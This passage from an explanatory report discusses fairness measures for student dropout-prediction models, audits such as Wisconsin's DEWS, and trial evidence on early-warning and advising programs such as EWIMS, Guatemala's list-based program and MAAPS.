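In selective use, the false alarm rate is the natural rate to compare, because a false alarm penalizes a capable student. Chouldechova shows how to calculate the average harm when everyone rated high-risk gets the same penalty. If the college refuses a $2,000 scholarship to each flagged student, students who would have succeeded lose an average of $116 in group A and $714 in group B. In supportive use, the same calculation works for the miss rate. If each flagged student gets ten hours of tutoring, students who would otherwise fail get an average of 3.6 hours in group A and 8.3 in group B.

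Saleiro and colleagues built this distinction into a "fairness tree", a chart that helps users choose a suitable measure by answering questions about the decision. If the intervention helps people, they recommend comparing either miss rates or the share of unflagged people who fail. If it could hurt people, they recommend comparing either false alarm rates or the share of flagged people who would have been fine.

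Saleiro and colleagues don't use the miss rate when places are very scarce. One of their projects helped a U.S. city choose 150 people for support from about 400,000 who had repeatedly been through its criminal justice system. Roughly 4 percent of the 400,000 would reoffend within six months, so even a perfect model would have missed 99 percent of the people who would reoffend. Comparing miss rates across groups would have been pointless, so they compared the reoffending rates of the people not chosen in each group.

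The failure rate among unflagged students can mislead too. If group A's unflagged students all have a 10 percent risk, while half of group B's have a 10 percent risk and half a 40 percent risk, B's unflagged students will fail two and a half times as often, even though every score is accurate and everyone faces the same threshold. Bird and colleagues prefer calibration as the measure for support programs for a related reason. Error rates average over a whole group, whereas poor calibration near the threshold means the college is passing over some students in favor of others at lower risk.

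But calibration alone doesn't protect students. Suppose the college ignores everything it knows about group B's students and gives all 1,000 a score of 30 percent. The scores are still calibrated, because 30 percent of the students do fail. But nobody in group B reaches the 50 percent threshold, so all 300 students who will fail go without help. Group B's false alarm rate also falls from 36 percent to zero. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this kind of trick to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people because of their neighborhood. With the COMPAS data, they equalized the false alarm rates of Black and white defendants by blurring the scores of Black defendants until those scores were barely better than chance.

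For a support program, a sensible audit would check calibration near the threshold, along with each group's miss rate and AUC to catch a model that ignores useful information. For admissions or scholarships, it would start with the false alarm rate. Statistical parity is harder to justify as a test of a predictive model. Hardt and colleagues point out that a college could satisfy it by admitting strong applicants from one group and weak ones from the other, as long as it admitted the same percentage of each group. Statistical parity would also rule out a perfect forecast whenever base rates differ. Chouldechova considers it better suited to admissions or hiring, where law or policy may call for equal proportions.

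### Do unequal error rates show unfairness?

Corbett-Davies and Goel think that error rates are a poor test of fairness for any use. In their view, a decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone. The right threshold depends on costs and benefits. If tutoring always prevented failure, and preventing a failure were worth twice the cost of the tutoring, the college should tutor everyone with a risk of 50 percent or more. The college in the example does this, and its error rates differ between the groups because more of group B's students are at high risk.

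Equalizing the error rates would then make things worse. To lower group B's false alarm rate to group A's, the college would have to withhold help from 420 students in group B who are worth helping. To cut group A's miss rate to group B's 17 percent, it would have to tutor about 670 more students in group A to reach 67 who would fail, and the tutoring would cost five times what preventing those failures is worth.

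Error rates can also change even when a college treats its students the same way. If the college recruited 700 more students into group B who were all certain to succeed and got no flags, B's false alarm rate would fall from 36 to 18 percent, though nothing would change for the students already there.

Hardt and colleagues defend equalized odds partly because it moves the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the institution, which then has a reason to collect better data. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a high false alarm rate needn't mean poor data. A model they fitted to the COMPAS data ranked Black defendants slightly better than white defendants (AUC of 0.76 versus 0.75), but had a much higher false alarm rate for Black defendants. The model in the example also ranks group B's students better.

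Their argument is persuasive when the scores are accurate and help is worth about the same to everyone. They accept that biased records can distort the scores, and that a single threshold isn't always best. A college may have good reason to give one group priority when places are short, or to use different admission standards because a diverse student body benefits everyone. They agree that past discrimination helps explain why groups differ in risk, but they don't think this makes the risk estimates inaccurate or unfair.

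Other critics start from that past discrimination. Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond "Fairness"* that a model can perform equally well for every group and still reproduce injustice. They object to the assumption that educational tools are generally beneficial and that the only task is to spread the benefits evenly. One of their examples is software that detects students' emotions and steers them toward states its designers consider good for learning. Schools already punish some students more harshly than others for how they behave, and software that read every face equally well would still enforce the same norms.

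McConvey and colleagues draw on similar work by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who argues that even a "fair" distribution may matter little if nobody addresses the power relations behind it. These arguments concern what to measure, and an adviser with 180 places can't use them to decide which students to call. But they explain why equal error rates can't show that a support program treats students justly.

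Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, makes the more practical objection that fairness measures describe an algorithm, while harm comes from the whole system of decisions around it. Companies that sell hiring software, for example, advertise that it has passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders test whether it predicts job performance. Error rates also count every missed student equally, although not every student who leaves needs a counselor. Narayanan would use fairness measures only as diagnostics that can alert a college to a problem somewhere in its decision-making, not as targets a model must meet.

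## What have audits of real student-risk models found?

Most audits test models that researchers built themselves. The main exception is Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which gave schools across the state real scores for about ten years. Journalists and academics have both examined it, and their findings seem to conflict.

### Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System

Wisconsin graduates about 90 percent of its high school students on time, but its racial gaps are among the widest in the United States. In 2022 the rate was 94 percent for white students, 82 percent for Hispanic students and 71 percent for Black students, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). In 2011 the state's Department of Public Instruction asked for $20 million to send directly to struggling districts. The governor instead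 cut nearly $800 million from state funding for public schools, including the $20 million. The department then looked for a cheaper way to close the gaps and began piloting DEWS in 2012.

DEWS estimated each middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. Perdomo and colleagues report that it used more than 40 predictors, including test scores, race, gender, family income, school size and the share of the school's students who were not white. Every year the department fitted new models to the five most recent cohorts whose graduation results it knew. The scores for eighth graders in 2020–21 were therefore based on students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.

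The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a help page for school staff, described the score as a number from 0 to 100. A student with a 60 was supposed to resemble earlier students who had graduated on time 60 percent of the time. Each score had a margin of error, usually about 3 points. A student was high-risk if her score plus the margin was below 78.5, low-risk if her score minus the margin was above 78.5, and moderate-risk otherwise.

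High school counselors mainly used the categories to decide which incoming ninth graders to look at first. The department recommended starting with the high-risk students but didn't require it. We don't know how many schools followed the advice. Perdomo and colleagues found that over two-thirds of districts regularly logged on to see the scores, but only 38 percent of the 80 districts that answered an informal survey by The Markup said they used the scores. Few educators had much training. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" one superintendent told The Markup. The department's guide for schools didn't mention that race, gender and eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch were important predictors.

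At least one city used the scores for more than offering help. Middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to pick students for a "Violence Free Zone" program, which included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. A student flagged by mistake could lose time in her regular class.

Perdomo and colleagues compared the eighth-grade scores of about 215,000 students in four cohorts with what later happened to them:

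| DEWS category | Share of students | Graduated on time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low risk | 83% | Nearly 97% |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% |
| High risk | 11% | Just under 70% |

Students DEWS labeled high-risk were about ten times as likely as low-risk students to miss graduating on time. The Markup reported that when DEWS predicted a student wouldn't graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. Both are fair descriptions of much the same result. When nine in ten students graduate, a flagged group can have a far higher dropout rate than average and still consist mostly of students who will graduate. Some of those students may have graduated because the flag brought them help, but Perdomo and colleagues can't rule out that the label had no effect.

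### Where the 42-point figure comes from

The best-known finding about DEWS is that its false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students. The rate was 18 points higher for Hispanic students than for white students. The department calculated these figures in an internal analysis in 2021, and The Markup obtained a summary and published them in 2023. Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts* wrongly credits them to researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, meaning Perdomo and colleagues.

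The definition is less clear. The Markup explained the false alarm rate as how often a student who was predicted not to graduate on time did graduate. Read literally, that is the share of flagged students who graduated, not the share of graduates who were flagged. The literal reading is very hard to reconcile with Perdomo and colleagues' finding that, at any given score, white students graduated more often than non-white students. Given that finding, we would expect flagged white students to graduate more often than flagged Black students, not 42 percentage points less often. The number makes much more sense as a false alarm rate in the usual sense, which would mean that Black graduates were far more likely than white graduates to have been labeled high risk.

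### Why equally at-risk white students came first

Perdomo and colleagues also found that among students with an actual 80 percent chance of graduating, white students scored around 35 on DEWS and non-white students scored closer to 60. A low score means high predicted risk, so a school that started with the lowest scores would reach the white students first, although both groups needed help equally. The pattern held across the whole range of scores, and it was similar for students with disabilities compared with other students and for students who qualified for free or reduced-price lunch compared with those who didn't.

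DEWS underestimated everyone's chances of graduating, contrary to what its help page told schools, but it underestimated white students' chances more. In one sense it was therefore more accurate for non-white students. But because counselors use the scores to compare students, the difference made non-white students seem less at risk than white students with the same real chances.

Here are invented counts that borrow those two scores. DEWS would label everyone with a 35 or a 60 high-risk.

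| | 1,000 white students | 1,000 non-white students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score of 35 | 50, of whom 40 graduate | None |
| Score of 60 | None | 400, of whom 320 graduate |
| Score of 90 | 950, of whom 900 graduate | 600, of whom 540 graduate |
| All graduates | 940 | 860 |
| False alarm rate | 40/940 (4%) | 320/860 (37%) |

The false alarm rate is 33 points higher for non-white students, because many more of them score below the cutoff. But if the counselors have time for only 50 students and start with the lowest scores, all 50 will be white. None of the 400 non-white students with high-risk labels will get a call, even though they have the same chance of dropping out.

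Fixing one problem would make the other worse. The department could reduce the false alarm gap by raising non-white students' scores, but that would push them even further down the list. Correcting the scores so that equally at-risk students ranked equally would put more non-white students below the cutoff relative to white students and widen the false alarm gap.

The 42-point figure compares Black and white students, while Perdomo and colleagues' non-white group also includes Asian, Hispanic and Native American students. They say it remains unclear whether DEWS widened graduation gaps. The ranking hurts students only if schools run out of help before they reach the end of the list, or if students just above the cutoff get less help than those just below it.

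The department took the DEWS data off school dashboards on October 12, 2023, about six months after The Markup's investigation, and said it was evaluating the system's future. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), two Black students from a Milwaukee suburb, Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, described their shock at learning that the state had been scoring students partly by race. Neither had known about DEWS before a reporter called. Newton, who was working three jobs while earning college credits, pointed out that test scores and behavior don't always explain why students drop out. Their accounts are good evidence of how students feel about such labels, but not of how the labels affected students' results.

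The department defended the system throughout, telling PBS Wisconsin that DEWS used the past to predict the future "in order to change course in the present". That is a reasonable aim for a support program, but it can be met only if the students most in need are near the top of the list.

### Virginia's community colleges

Bird and colleagues found a similar problem in Virginia with the course and degree models described earlier. They fitted the degree model on 323,182 students and tested it on 62,618 who enrolled later. 34 percent of students finished. Colleges mostly need predictions for students who have been enrolled for a term or two, so the researchers cut each past student's record short at random to match how long current students had been enrolled.

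Both models overestimated Black students' chances of success relative to white students with similar scores. If a college used the course model to flag the riskiest 30 percent of students, 54 percent of the flagged white students would pass, but only 47 percent of the flagged Black students would. Some Black students would therefore miss out on help that went to white students at lower risk.

Bird and colleagues measured the size of this bias with a procedure taken from a study of health care:

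1. Flag every student whose score is below the threshold.
2. If the flagged Black students succeed less often than the flagged white students, add the Black student with the lowest score among those not yet flagged, and remove the white student with the highest score among those flagged.
3. Repeat until the two flagged groups succeed at the same rate.

For the course model, with the riskiest 10 percent flagged, this procedure increased the number of Black students flagged by 23 percent and reduced the number of white students flagged by 14 percent. The share of Black students flagged rose from 14.1 to 17.3 percent. Results were similar at other thresholds. A college couldn't use this method to fix its list, because the procedure requires knowing who will succeed.

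The procedure probably overstates the bias somewhat. It compares the average success rates of the two flagged groups, which can differ even when every score is right. If more of the flagged Black students have extremely low scores, they will succeed less often on average, and the procedure will keep swapping students. That can't explain the whole result for the course model, since Black students also did worse than white students within nearly every narrow band of scores. It's a bigger concern for the degree model, where the measured bias was nearly four times as large when the college flagged the riskiest 10 percent as when it flagged the riskiest half. Among the riskiest 30 percent, 96.6 percent of Black students and 95.9 percent of white students left without a degree or certificate. Swapping one of these students for another matters to the students, because it changes who gets help, but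 it barely changes how well the college finds those who will leave.

The bias was more than twice as large among first-time students as among returning students. Of the five most popular courses, the model had much less bias in second-semester English, the only one that students usually can't take in their first term. This supports the idea that sparse student records are part of the cause. Fitting a separate model for each popular course didn't reduce the bias, so it doesn't seem to come from Black and white students choosing different courses.

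By the usual error rates, however, the course model served Black students better. When it flagged every student whose predicted chance of passing was below average, it caught about 60 percent of the Black students who went on to fail and 52 percent of the white students who did, so it missed a smaller share of Black students. As in Wisconsin, this happens because a larger share of Black students have low scores, even though those scores still overstate their chances of passing. The AUC was slightly lower for Black students in both models, by 3 percent in the course model and 1.5 percent in the degree model.

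The same miscalibration would help Black students if a college used the degree model to choose students for an honors program. Among students with the highest scores, Black students were less likely to finish than white students with equal scores, so they would get some places that would otherwise go to white students. When Bird and colleagues added race as a predictor, the bias fell in the course model but not in the degree model.

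### Black, Hispanic, Asian and white students across the United States

*Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024) used a national sample instead of one college system. The data came from the Education Longitudinal Study of 2002, a federal survey that followed students who were in tenth grade that year. Four types of model predicted which students who attended a four-year college would have a bachelor's degree eight years after they were due to finish high school. The models used 27 common predictors, such as grades, family background and the share of students at the high school who received subsidized lunches. The four types were about equally accurate, at 77 percent on average.

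The paper counts predicted success as the positive result, so the table below swaps its error rates to match the definitions used here. The forecasts come from a random forest.

| Group | Earned a degree | Forecast to earn one | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian | 73% | 89% | 6% | 73% |
| White | 72% | 84% | 12% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 61% | 21% | 28% |
| Black | 56% | 60% | 19% | 33% |

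Among students who would have graduated, a college using these forecasts for admission would reject about 20 percent of Black and Hispanic students, 12 percent of white students and 6 percent of Asian students. If it used them to offer tutoring, it would overlook about two-thirds of the white students and nearly three-quarters of the Asian students who were going to leave.

The model also exaggerated the gaps between groups. The share of White students who earned degrees was less than 10 percentage points higher than the share of Hispanic students who did, but the model forecast a gap of 23 points. Turning probabilities into yes-or-no forecasts can exaggerate gaps even when the probabilities are right. With a cutoff of 50 percent, for example, students who each have a 70 percent chance of graduating are all forecast to succeed, and students who each have a 45 percent chance are all forecast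 to fail. Gándara and colleagues didn't test calibration, so we can't tell from their audit how much of the exaggeration comes from wrong probabilities and how much from the cutoff.

The data are also old. These students applied to college around 2004, and the last degrees in the study date from about 2012. Racial gaps in college completion, and their causes, may have changed since. The main results leave out students with missing information, who may differ from the rest. The error rates for Black and Hispanic students also varied more when the researchers split the data differently, partly because the survey included fewer of them. A real college would normally fit its model to its own students, using records of their course performance. The study is good evidence that common predictors produce unequal errors, but we shouldn't expect a particular college's system to have the error rates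 in the table.

Other American studies, several of which Baker and Hawn review, mostly agree on the direction once we put them into the same terms. Anderson and colleagues (2019) predicted graduation at one university and found more misses among white students and more false alarms among Latino students. Yu and colleagues (2021) predicted dropout and found more false alarms and fewer misses among students who were neither white nor Asian.

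The size of the difference varies a lot, though. Baker and Hawn report that Christie and colleagues (2019) found only very small racial differences in a school dropout model, and that Hu and Rangwala's models for predicting course failure did worse for Black students in some courses but not in others. Kai and colleagues (2017) tried two types of decision tree for predicting who would stay in an online college program, and one treated Black and white students much more equally than the other. So we can learn little from an audit of one model about how biased another will be.

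### Students outside the United States, and differences other than race

Newer audits of differences by income and disability mainly use British data. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) tested four types of model that predict from a student's earlier answers whether she will answer the next question correctly. Tutoring software uses such models to choose what to teach next, so they aren't early warning systems, but for both, it matters which students get useful predictions. On data from Eedi, an online mathematics platform, every model did worse for students eligible for free school meals, with an AUC about 2 points lower than for other students. Gender made almost no difference.

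The pattern reversed on a second dataset, OULAD, which comes from the Open University, a British distance-learning university. The models were less accurate for women, but the audit found no significant difference by disability, by how deprived a student's area was, or by earlier education. The differences were small, and in one of the four models the gender difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Still, the same kind of model can be fair to women on one platform and biased against them on another.

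The finding on disability is only partly reassuring. A model can rank students with and without disabilities equally accurately and still give different scores to students at equal risk. The Wisconsin audit, which covered a system that schools were using, found unequal scores for students with disabilities. OULAD also records only declared disabilities, so students who didn't declare one are counted with everybody else, which could hide a difference.

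Disabled students are usually a small share of any dataset, so chance alone can produce a gap or conceal one. *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data* (2026) argues that studies of this kind rarely report the uncertainty in their estimates of how a gap changes. It simulates different rules for helping students and estimates how each would change the retention gap between students with and without a disability. It then repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data to see how much the estimates vary. The rules were simulated with a fitted model and not tested on real students.

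The evidence on language is thinner. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of AI in education, describes tests of three risk models that all showed notable bias by first language, parents' education, gender and the amount of reading at home. In Ontario, McConvey and colleagues used 168,550 student records to build a model like those that vendors sell. It flagged domestic students and students of traditional college age most often, and gave international students the highest predicted success. Such a system may therefore be among the most likely to miss students working in a third language, like the fictional one described earlier. The Ontario study mainly tested whether corrections could fix such differences, and found that they mostly moved the errors from one group to another.

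Rural students have received even less attention. The clearest evidence in Baker and Hawn's review is the study of emotion-detecting software mentioned earlier, which didn't predict dropout. They suggest that research is scarce because visiting remote districts is expensive, though studying students in some city districts is expensive too because those districts restrict research so heavily. Wisconsin's scores covered both rural and urban districts and could have supported an audit by location, but Perdomo and colleagues compared students by race, disability, family income and gender.

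### What researchers have not tested

Baker and Hawn found that most studies of bias in educational algorithms look at race, gender or nationality, and that most use American data. Of the studies of race they reviewed, only the graduation study reported results for Indigenous students, and it included just 44. They found little research on disability, family income or children from military families. They also cite a survey by Paquette and colleagues (2020) of educational data mining papers that used demographic information. About half of those papers used it as a predictor without testing whether the model worked equally well for each group.

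Nearly all audits compare groups. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (2025) instead tests whether a student's prediction would have been different if she had belonged to another group, with everything that follows from that changed too. Suppose a disabled student has low attendance because her campus has no working elevator. Changing "disabled" to "not disabled" in her record would leave the attendance figure unchanged, but a counterfactual test would also estimate what her attendance would have been without the disability. The paper reports finding no earlier work that applied this test in education. The result depends on a theory of what causes what, and people can reasonably disagree about the theory.

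The largest gap is in testing the products that schools buy. The Virginia study, the national study, the Ontario study and the British audits all used models that researchers had built. These show what ordinary data and methods tend to produce, but a vendor may use different predictors, a different target outcome or a different threshold. Each of these can change who gets flagged. Vendors often treat their models as trade secrets, and McConvey and colleagues had to build a stand-in because colleges usually can't inspect the model they pay for. Baker and Hawn note that researchers have reported fewer cases of biased algorithms affecting real outcomes in education than in criminal justice or health care. With so few audits of working products, we can't tell whether education has fewer such cases or whether researchers haven't looked enough to find them.

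A college can run most of these checks without seeing inside the model. Bird and colleagues needed only students' predicted scores and eventual results for most of their analysis, and they suggest that colleges ask vendors for the raw scores. Perdomo and colleagues similarly compared stored scores with later graduations. But the college has to keep the scores as staff originally saw them, and record who received help so that students who succeeded because of it don't count as false alarms.

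## Do early-warning and advising systems raise graduation rates, and for whom?

An audit compares a model's forecasts with what later happened. It's harder to tell whether using the model changed the outcome, because that requires estimating how the same students would have done without it. Purdue University's Course Signals shows how such an estimate can go wrong. From 2007, the system put a red, yellow or green light on students' course pages and prompted instructors to contact those in trouble. Purdue reported better grades and retention. As *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* recounts, critics later pointed out that students who stayed longer had more chances to take courses that used the system. So students with several such courses would have had better retention even if the lights had no effect.

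### Trials in American high schools

Random assignment avoids this problem, because chance decides which schools get the system. Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017), in *Getting students on track for graduation*, randomly divided 73 high schools in three Midwestern states. In 2014–15, 37 of them began using the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS), a seven-step process for spotting students in trouble and planning help for them. The other 36 carried on as usual. A year later the researchers compared 37,671 students in their first two years of high school:

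| Share of students who | EWIMS schools | Other schools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed at least 10 percent of class time | 10% | 14% |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% |
| Had a grade average of 2.0 or lower | 17% | 19% |
| Were suspended | 9% | 9% |
| Had too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce differences that large. The average grade was also slightly higher in the EWIMS schools (2.98 versus 2.87). In summarizing this trial, Perdomo and colleagues mention only the fall in absence, but the fall in course failure was just as large.

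It isn't clear what caused these gains. Most EWIMS schools carried out little of the seven-step process, and they didn't review student data more often than the other schools or offer more kinds of help. Faria and colleagues didn't measure graduation, since the students were still two or three years from finishing. Students who attend more and fail fewer courses graduate more often, but that doesn't prove improving attendance will raise graduation.

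*An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention* (Mac Iver, Stein and colleagues, 2019) tested a more expensive program in 41 high schools in one state. Each school in the program got a half-time staff member who tracked ninth-graders' warning signs and worked with a team to respond. IES, the research arm of the U.S. Department of Education, puts the cost at about $44,000 per school per year. About 61 percent of the ninth-graders qualified for free or reduced-price lunch, and 38 percent were African American.

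The program had no significant effect on either of the two main outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance, the attendance rate and the share of ninth-grade credits that students earned. Students in the program schools were less likely to be chronically absent, as in the EWIMS trial, but not significantly less likely to fail a course. Mac Iver and colleagues think one reason is that the comparison schools had already adopted similar practices, which is plausible because early warning systems were common by then. If so, the trial partly compared one way of tracking students with another.

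The effects may also depend on students' age. A trial in 62 middle and high schools tested Diplomas Now, a school turnaround program that also relies on early warning indicators. MDRC's *Addressing Early Warning Indicators* (2016) found that the program increased the share of sixth-graders with no warning signs but had no significant effect on ninth-graders' attendance, behavior or grades.

### Wisconsin's high-risk label

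Wisconsin's dropout early-warning system, DEWS, is one of the few for which researchers have estimated an effect on graduation. Schools were not randomly assigned to use it, but researchers can fairly compare students just above and below its cutoff of 78.5. A student whose score plus margin of error came to 78.4 was rated high-risk and one whose total was 78.6 was not, though the two are practically alike.

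Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design on the 1,888 students within one point of the 78.5 cutoff whose districts logged on to the system at least once a year. They fitted one straight line to the graduation results of students just below the cutoff and another to the results of those just above it, then measured the jump between the lines at the cutoff. If nothing else about students changes abruptly at that point, the jump is the effect of the high-risk rating.

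The rating raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data) from −2 to 11.6 points. The effect could therefore be zero or slightly negative, though a gain is more likely than a loss. Moving from low to moderate risk had an estimated effect of 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

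A 5-point gain in graduation rates would be substantial for the students who got it, about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But DEWS rated only 11 percent of students high-risk, so if their graduation rate rose by 5 points, the state's would rise by about half a point. The effect on the graduation gap would also be modest. If half of Black students and a tenth of white students were rated high-risk (both shares are invented), the gain would be 2.5 points for Black students and 0.5 for white students, which would cut a gap of 23 points to 21.

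This method estimates only the effect of a rating on students near the cutoff, who are usually at lower risk than others in the high-risk group. It can't measure the effect of having DEWS compared with not having it. If a counselor used the list to help students on both sides of the cutoff, there would be no jump at the cutoff, even if the help worked. When Perdomo and colleagues repeated the analysis for non-white students and for those eligible for free or reduced-price lunch, the estimates fell in the same range of −2 to 12 points. There's no sign that the rating helped one group more than another, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference.

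### A list of names in Guatemala

In Guatemala, about a third of students drop out between sixth and seventh grade, when they move from primary to lower secondary school. Haimovich, Vazquez and Adelman (2021), in *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention*, evaluated a government program that tried to reduce this. In 2018 the trial randomly divided 4,000 primary schools into four equal groups:

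1. The first group got half a day of training, a short guide and a letter from the education minister. The training covered how to explain what more schooling does for earnings and how to help families apply for scholarships.
2. The second group got all this and a list of the sixth-graders whom a model rated likely to drop out.
3. The third group got the training, the list and monthly online reminders.
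4. The fourth group got nothing.

The program reduced dropout by an estimated 1.3 percentage points and cost less than $3 per student. Boys and higher-risk students gained most, as did students in larger schools, which tend to be nearer to a secondary school. The study measured whether students were still enrolled the following April, so it is unknown how many finished ninth grade.

This trial is unusual because it separates the prediction from the rest of the program. The three versions reduced dropout by 1.1 to 1.5 points, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. Giving schools a list of names therefore had no detectable added effect, even though the model identified 82 percent of the students who would drop out and teachers' official reports had identified fewer than 5 percent. But a report created extra paperwork for the school, so teachers may have known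 about many students they didn't report. The training also told schools without a list to focus on the students they thought most at risk.

The estimate depends on a statistical adjustment. Although schools were assigned at random, those in the program started with a dropout rate of 36 percent, against 34 percent in the comparison schools, a difference larger than the program's estimated effect. Haimovich and colleagues corrected for this using each school's results from earlier years, which is a reasonable method, but a simple comparison after the program would have been misleading. Some schools also didn't take part as planned, and some comparison schools got the materials. After accounting for this, the researchers estimated an effect of about 3 percentage points in the schools that took part because of the trial, though this figure is much less precise.

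### The MAAPS trial at 11 universities

The Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS) trial began in autumn 2016 at 11 large American public universities, including Georgia State University, where Schechtman and colleagues studied its advisers. Ithaka S+R, the research organization that evaluated the trial, randomly selected 10,946 new students who had low incomes or were the first in their families to go to college, and randomly assigned half of them to MAAPS. Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment* reports the results after six years.

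Each of those students got a dedicated adviser. Most advisers started with 150 students or fewer, far fewer than usual. They helped each student plan a degree and contacted students when an alert showed they were going off track. The other half got their university's ordinary advising.

Among the 10,037 students in the final analysis, 70 percent of both groups had earned a bachelor's degree after six years. The standard error was about 1 point, so MAAPS is unlikely to have raised graduation by more than 2 points on average. The share who had graduated or were still enrolled at least half-time was 76 percent with MAAPS and 77 percent without it, which was not a significant difference. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that helped fund the study, judged it well conducted. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the two-year results were public, but that matters little for a finding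 of no effect.

At the University of California, Riverside, persistence was 80 percent with MAAPS and 85 percent without it. This is weak evidence of harm. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 6 percent of the time (p = 0.06), and with 11 universities, there's about an even chance that at least one would show such a difference by luck. Graduation rates were nearly equal (77 and 78 percent). The difference in persistence came mainly from students still enrolled in spring 2022 without a degree, 20 with MAAPS and 38 without it.

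Georgia State was the only university where MAAPS students graduated significantly more often:

| Georgia State students | Ordinary advising | MAAPS | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 964 | 61% | 68% | +7 points |
| 418 Black students | 55% | 70% | +15 points |
| 520 other students | 68% | 69% | +1 point |

Among students in the trial who had ordinary advising, Black students' graduation rate was 13 percentage points lower than other students'. The gap disappeared with MAAPS. The model behind Georgia State's alerts did not use race, and the program gave Black students no special priority.

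### How far to trust the Georgia State result

Georgia State's overall gain of 7 points has a 95 percent interval of roughly 1 to 13 points. Even if MAAPS had no effect at any of the 11 universities, there would be about an 18 percent chance that at least one would show a difference this statistically significant. But a real effect was most likely at Georgia State, because it designed the program and, as Schechtman and colleagues note, its MAAPS students already had higher grades and about six more credits than the comparison group after four years.

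The result for Black students is more striking but less certain. Its p-value is 0.002, and the interval is roughly 6 to 24 points. However, Ithaka S+R looked at this group because an exploratory analysis had shown gains for the same students after four years. The six-year result shows that those gains lasted, but it isn't an independent test of whether the program helps Black students.

Results from the other universities don't confirm the 15-point gain for Black students at Georgia State. Across all 11 universities, MAAPS raised Black students' graduation rate by 3 points with a standard error of 5, so the effect could easily be zero. Georgia State had a third of these students. If its Black students gained 15 points, those at the other ten universities must have done about 3 points worse with MAAPS than without it, on average.

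Among all 562 Georgia State students from underrepresented minority groups, the estimated gain was only 6 points. If those 562 include the 418 Black students, the other 144 had a graduation rate roughly 20 points lower with MAAPS than without it. With so few students, this could be chance or an error in the data, but it's a reason not to assume that a program that helped Black students at one university would help other underserved groups.

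Ithaka S+R suggests that Black students may have gained more because they got more advising. Over four years they averaged 23.3 contacts with their advisers, compared with 21.2 for other MAAPS students. That 10 percent difference seems too small to explain why Black students gained 15 points and the others gained 1. The same amount of contact may have helped Black students more, whose graduation rate under ordinary advising was much lower.

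Georgia State may also have run the program better or for longer. The other universities stopped after three years. Ithaka S+R reports that Georgia State continued for all six years, but elsewhere in the same report it says the program ended there in spring 2020, after four. Georgia State already had a central advising office, so MAAPS advisers became their students' only advisers. Eight other universities added a MAAPS adviser to the one students already had, and some students were confused or preferred their original adviser. Six universities lost staff within two years, which pushed caseloads well above 150, and a few had no working alert system for the first half of the program.

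These differences occurred together, so the trial can't show which one mattered. A single adviser doesn't seem to be enough, because another university used that arrangement without a significant gain. Georgia State's advisers also didn't contact students more often than advisers elsewhere. Ithaka S+R credits the quality of Georgia State's alerts and support services, but no one tested these separately.

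We also don't know how much the predictions contributed to Georgia State's gain. MAAPS students got advisers with small caseloads, degree planning and alerts together, and no group got a small-caseload adviser without alerts. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of predicting who would struggle from the effect of giving students advisers with more time for them. The comparison group can't separate these effects either, because its students also got advising based on data, only less intensive.

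### What the advisers contributed

Schechtman and colleagues tried to find out how much depended on the advisers' judgment. They paired students whose records looked nearly identical and checked whether an adviser's choice to act for only one of them was related to their later outcomes. If it was, the adviser may have known something that the records didn't show, or the action itself may have made a difference. The five types of action that showed such a relationship made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions in the analysis, which is the basis for the earlier estimate that advisers plausibly used outside information for two in three.

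This probably overstates how often they did so, because it counts every action of a type that passed, including routine ones. One of the five types was recommending a schedule, which advisers did for most students. Students who ask about next term's courses are also likely to return whatever the adviser says.

Schechtman and colleagues also matched students only on what Georgia State knew when they enrolled, such as high school grades and test scores, and didn't have the risk scores that advisers saw. An adviser who reacted to an October alert about poor grades could therefore appear to be using private knowledge, even though the information came from the early warning system. The most common reason advisers gave for telling a student to make an appointment was that she hadn't made one or had missed one, which a computer could also record.

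Other notes contain details missing from ordinary student records. One adviser scheduled a student's classes close together because a health condition made walking difficult. Another let a student drop a math course because she wanted to concentrate on it in the summer. A third student wanted to put off math just to have a break, and her adviser urged her to take it now so that she wouldn't fall behind. If a model flagged both of these students as struggling in math, the flag wouldn't show that they needed different advice.

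Three of the five types of action were associated with worse results, such as lower grades. The notes suggest this was not because the advice was harmful, though it could have been, but because advisers were acting on serious problems they had learned of. For example, one student they asked to come in had no permanent place to live.

### Newer evidence from other countries

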